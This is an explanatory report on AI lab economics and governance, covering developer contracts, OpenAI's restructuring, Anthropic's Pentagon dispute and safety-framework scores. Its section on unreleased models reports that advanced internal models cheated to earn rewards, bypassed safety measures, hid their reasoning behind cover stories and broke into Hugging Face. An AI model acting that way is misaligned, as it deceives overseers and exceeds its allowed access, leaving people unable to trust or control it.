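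The test should measure the cost of a finished task, including mistakes. Suppose a task requires the model to read 50,000 tokens and write 5,000, which costs $0.40 with GPT-5.5 and $0.08 with Luna. If GPT-5.5 fails on 10% of tasks, Luna fails on 40%, and each failure takes $1 of staff time to fix, the average costs are $0.50 and $0.48, so the 80% saving on tokens shrinks to 4% overall. Running 200 such tasks on both models would cost under $100 in tokens, so the main expense is the time spent judging the answers. With only 200 tasks, a gap between 90% and 85% success could easily be due to chance.

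Developers should negotiate a **notice period** longer than the time they need to move to another model. If moving takes eight weeks and the lab gives five days' notice, the product could be without a model for 51 days. For a company with sales of $200,000 a month, that puts about $335,000 of revenue at risk, which is more than the migration would cost. The 76 days' notice that OpenAI gave Cursor would have been enough for an eight-week move.

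A good contract would also say what happens if someone buys the developer, whether the notice period covers new models as well as existing ones, and how long the lab will keep a particular version available. OpenAI's refusal to supply Astra shows why new models matter, since a coding tool that offers only old ones soon loses customers. A small developer may have little power to negotiate these terms. Labs offer lower prices for long commitments, but Forrester advises buyers to resist long contracts because they make it harder to leave. A long notice period with a small minimum spend is usually better for the developer than a discount.

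**An open-weight model is a useful fallback.** Once a developer has downloaded a model's weights, its maker can't switch the model off, though the developer should check that the licence allows commercial use. Hosting companies also run open-weight models, so the developer doesn't have to own the hardware. Demirer and colleagues counted 14 such models that at least ten hosts offered, so if one host raises its price or closes, the developer can move to another.

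A fallback model is more reliable if it handles some of the work every day. Suppose a product spends $12 per subscriber on a closed model, and half of that spending is for work simple enough for an open-weight model that costs 90% less. Moving that work would cut the total to $6.60. If the closed model's price then rose by 50%, the total would be $9.60 instead of $18. The saving will be smaller if the cheaper model needs more attempts. Some customers will have chosen the product because it runs on Claude or GPT, and a fallback won't satisfy them.

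Developers should have someone follow their provider's announcements, including model retirement dates, new products and changes to subscription limits. Anthropic says it emails customers when it updates its commercial terms or usage policy, so that person should receive those emails. News about a developer's own company can also affect its access to models, as a takeover report did for Windsurf. A developer discussing a sale should ask its main lab about continued access before the talks become public, if confidentiality allows.

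## How to tell whether legal form changed a product decision

Critics of OpenAI's restructuring expected it to make the company more commercial, because investors who could earn unlimited returns would push harder for products that made money. The rival explanation is that computing costs and competition would have pushed OpenAI the same way under any legal form. Both explanations predict advertising, coding agents and large business contracts, so OpenAI's sale of these products doesn't show which explanation is right. Comparisons over time and between companies can help a little.

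### Four tests

| Test | What would suggest that legal form mattered | What happened | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | OpenAI becomes commercial only after October 2025 | It launched most of its products before then | Companies can act in anticipation |
| Same form, different strategy | PBCs make similar choices | OpenAI runs ads and Anthropic doesn't | The two have different customers and different controlling bodies |
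| Different form, same strategy | Ordinary companies choose differently from PBCs | Google, Meta and Microsoft put ads in their assistants too | Google and Meta were already advertising businesses |
| Documents | Records show a board, trust or charter deciding the matter | OpenAI's safety committee formally delayed two releases | Most records are private |

#### Timing

OpenAI sold API access from 2020 and ChatGPT subscriptions from 2023. It bought the device company io and launched Sora and the in-chat checkout in 2025, before the recapitalization that October. Advertising came shortly afterwards, but the work probably began under the old legal form, because OpenAI postponed an advertising project on 2 December 2025, only five weeks after the recapitalization closed. In the following months OpenAI cut more consumer products than it added.

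The timing therefore gives little support to the claim that the new legal form made OpenAI commercial, but it doesn't rule it out. Investors had required the change as a condition of their funding since autumn 2024, so OpenAI's managers could have planned their 2025 products for the shareholders they expected to have.

Anthropic is a rough comparison because it was already a PBC in 2021 and did not change form in 2025. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was about three and a half times its revenue for all of 2025, so a lab can evidently become much more commercial without restructuring. But this compares only one company that changed form with one that didn't, so any other difference between them could also explain the result. Anthropic's stock market listing will allow another before-and-after comparison, but its shares have traded for less than three weeks.

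#### Same form, different strategy

OpenAI and Anthropic are both PBCs, but OpenAI chose to show ads and Anthropic chose not to, so PBC status alone can't have determined the choice. Other parts of their governance might have, since the OpenAI Foundation shares in the profit from ads and Anthropic's trust has no economic stake. The difference in their customers explains the choices at least as well, because Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses and had little to gain from ads. Comparing only two companies can't separate these explanations. There would be better evidence that governance mattered if Anthropic gained hundreds of millions of free users and still refused to show them ads.

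#### Different form, same strategy

The ads in Google's, Meta's and Microsoft's assistants suggest that having a large free audience influences the decision to run ads more than a company's charter does. But advertising already paid for most of what Google and Meta do, so they are weak evidence of what OpenAI would have done as an ordinary corporation.

With so few companies, even a perfect match between legal form and a product decision would prove little. Suppose there were four comparable labs, two PBCs and two ordinary corporations, and two of the four ran ads. If chance alone decided which two, both would be the ordinary corporations one time in six. With six labs, three of each kind and three running ads, the chance of a perfect match would fall to one in twenty, but there are hardly six comparable labs in the world.

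#### Documents

The most direct evidence that legal form changed a product decision is a record of who made the decision. The best example is Zico Kolter's testimony that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a body with legal authority, had formally requested two delays. OpenAI's advertising principles, by contrast, are company policy, and no public record shows the Foundation deciding whether ChatGPT should carry ads.

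Board records can understate or overstate how much legal form affected a product decision. Managers may drop a plan because they expect the board to refuse it, which leaves no record of the board's influence. Lawyers also advise PBC boards to write down how they weighed each interest, so minutes can make a decision that management had already made look like the board's own.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

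Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test of a PBC comes when "the question of public benefit becomes costly". Refusing ads cost Anthropic little, but refusing the Pentagon's contract terms cost it much more.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It had loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), citing a court opinion, reports that Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic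 three days to accept the wording, and that Anthropic refused on 26 February.

President Trump then announced that the government would remove Anthropic from all federal systems, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that it supported all lawful national security uses of AI apart from those two exceptions. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

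The contract was worth about 4% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, which the company could easily have replaced. But the Pentagon had threatened the designation before Anthropic refused, so Anthropic's leaders knew they were risking more than the contract. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

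#### The court cases

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

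On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the other designation of Anthropic as a risk under a 2018 law on government supply chains. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from Defense Department work, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

The majority held that a supplier's motive is irrelevant under the 2018 law. The judges were concerned that Anthropic could train any new version of Claude to refuse work the military needs. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but wrote that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company favored AI regulation.

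Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered deliberate, deceptive sabotage, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it has overturned three rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

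On the majority's reading, a PBC's public purpose is not a defence. An ordinary corporation that refused the same term to protect its brand would have faced the same risk.

#### Why Anthropic refused

Technical risk explains only part of the refusal. Anthropic says AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, an objection that a better model might one day resolve. But it opposes domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, and a more reliable model would not resolve that objection.

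Anthropic may also have acted partly out of concern for its reputation, since it presents itself to customers and recruits as the careful lab. However, the company says the designation damaged its reputation shortly before it sold shares to the public. A lab that cared only about its image among investors would probably have looked for a compromise.

Leadership best explains the refusal. Hegseth made his demand to Amodei, who refused and publicly defended the decision. In a March statement, Anthropic said its two limits concerned "high-level usage areas" and that military operations were for the military to decide. No board vote or advice from the Long-Term Benefit Trust appears in the public record. The trust couldn't have decided the matter itself, because it has no authority over contracts.

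PBC status probably made the refusal easier to defend against a stockholder's lawsuit over the lost revenue. But the directors of an ordinary corporation could have made the same choice and cited legal risk or the loss of valued staff.

Other labs' choices do not correspond to their legal form either. OpenAI, also a PBC, announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the threatened designation, and Google signed one later in the year. The comparison would be fairer if all three companies' contract terms were public. Anthropic said that even OpenAI had later described the announcement of its deal as confusing.

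Anthropic's own conduct also varied. It held to its two limits against the government for months, but relaxed its data retention rule for business customers in less than three months. The charter was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how much the leaders cared about each rule and what the company stood to lose by keeping it.

### Models the labs have not released

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in late November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than those they sold. The article draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Some thought researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

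According to the sources, developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating to earn the reward, which can include bypassing safety measures. The sources also said that researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch dangerous plans, but the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or produced a harmless-looking cover story.

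Technical risk is therefore the most plausible reason for holding the models back. OpenAI and Anthropic have different controlling bodies, but they reportedly face the same difficulties and are having the same debate. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold back "even when it costs us" and had delayed training a recent model to improve security. Neither spokesperson credited a board, committee or trust with these decisions.

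It is also unclear how much the companies give up by holding a model back. Every lab has models in testing that are better than the ones it sells, so a gap is normal. A lab can also profit from an unreleased model by using it for research. Mowshowitz describes using AI to improve AI as the core of Anthropic's business plan, which gives the company a reason to keep its best model for internal use for a time even if releasing it posed no danger.

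A model withheld from customers can still be dangerous. OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A governing body concerned chiefly with danger would have to supervise internal use as closely as public releases.

An outsider would learn more from a case in which a lab held back a model even after a rival released a similar one and customers began to leave. It would be strong evidence that governance mattered if a dated record showed that OpenAI's committee, or the directors elected by Anthropic's trust, had insisted on holding the model back against management's wishes. For now, we have the accounts of some employees, who told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. They know more than outsiders, and their fear suggests that they don't expect the formal safeguards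 to be enough.

### Scores for written safety policies

A comparison of the labs' published safety policies may be weaker evidence that legal form matters than it first appears. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) assessed twelve companies' policies on managing catastrophic risks. It scored them from 0% to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company states the most risk it is willing to accept, perhaps as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage.

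The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, covering how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and governs the whole process. The governance criteria concern who makes decisions, who can challenge them, whether anyone audits the process, what the board oversees, whether staff can speak up and what the company publishes.

| Company | Legal form when the comparison appeared | Governance score | Overall score |
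|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC | 49% | 34% |
| G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi | Ordinary company | 38% | 24% |
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit | 35% | 33% |
| Microsoft | Listed corporation | 25% | 18% |
| xAI | Ordinary corporation | 16% | 16% |
| Meta | Listed corporation | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | Subsidiary of a listed corporation | 12% | 20% |
| Median of all twelve | | 20% | 18% |

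Anthropic gained points for having a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who approves relevant decisions about training and release. Most companies scored 0% on this measure. OpenAI scored 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, which advises management on a model's dangers. But no company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

The two PBCs' lead in the overall ranking is weak evidence that legal form caused their scores. G42 beat OpenAI on governance without being a PBC, although SaferAI, which ran the comparison, had contributed to G42's policy. OpenAI published its policy in April 2025, when it was still a capped-profit company. People who care about safety may both choose an unusual legal form and write more detailed policies, in which case neither causes the other. Anthropic's score is also out of date because the company replaced the scored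 policy in February 2026.

Even a current score would measure only what a company has written, and Stelling and colleagues point out that a company may do more or less than it promises. xAI said in its policy that it would share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model. The scores also don't measure how good a procedure is. A company can earn points for setting a danger threshold even if the threshold is so high that no model reaches it in time.

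OpenAI shows that a lab's policy and conduct can differ. Its advisory group was among the highest-scoring on paper, but in July 2026 the company resumed tests on agents that had crashed one of its servers. Rankings also depend on which evidence researchers count. Meta finished just ahead of Google DeepMind in this comparison, but AI Lab Watch, which also considers safety research and other conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

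### Why it is hard to slow down alone

Directors who want to be cautious still have to consider what competitors will do. Suppose two labs each earn $10 billion a quarter. If only one delays its next model, a fifth of its customers might leave, mostly for the other lab, and it would lose $2 billion a quarter. If both delay, customers have nowhere better to go, and each lab might lose only a tenth as much, $200 million, from buyers who decide to wait.

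The labs describe their position in similar terms. In July 2026, senior employees at several of them signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic commits in its prospectus to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too.

On 12 September Amodei published an essay that urged AI companies to cooperate on slowing development. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the SpaceX business that makes Grok. They argue that the companies had agreed to compete less, which would leave subscribers with less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs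 want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States.

They complain that the labs took a "shortcut" by replacing individual responsibility with collective restraint. They don't object to a single company slowing down for safety. Their argument is weakened by the possibility that competition prevents each lab from being responsible alone, as the July statement suggests. It still has some force, because competitors often have good public reasons for agreements that also protect their profits, and customers can't easily tell whether an agreement serves the public or the companies.

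The suit may fail because the plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, and three executives who publicly agree with a rival's essay haven't necessarily made one. But even an unsuccessful suit can discourage the detailed talks a joint slowdown would need, for example about how long to pause and how each lab would check on the others.

PBC status doesn't exempt a company from antitrust law. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover certain safety conversations. Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety rules but said OpenAI could begin without waiting for an exemption. An exemption looks unlikely soon. Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would support one, and Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

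If the labs managed to slow down together, it would be harder to judge the effect of legal form. PBCs and subsidiaries of listed companies would behave alike because they had agreed to, so comparing them would not show how their charters affect them.

An agreement among American labs would also leave out their Chinese competitors. Kreps points to Chinese open-source models that will probably tell users whatever they want to know, and asks whether American companies will begin to "rethink some of those guardrails" as this competition grows.
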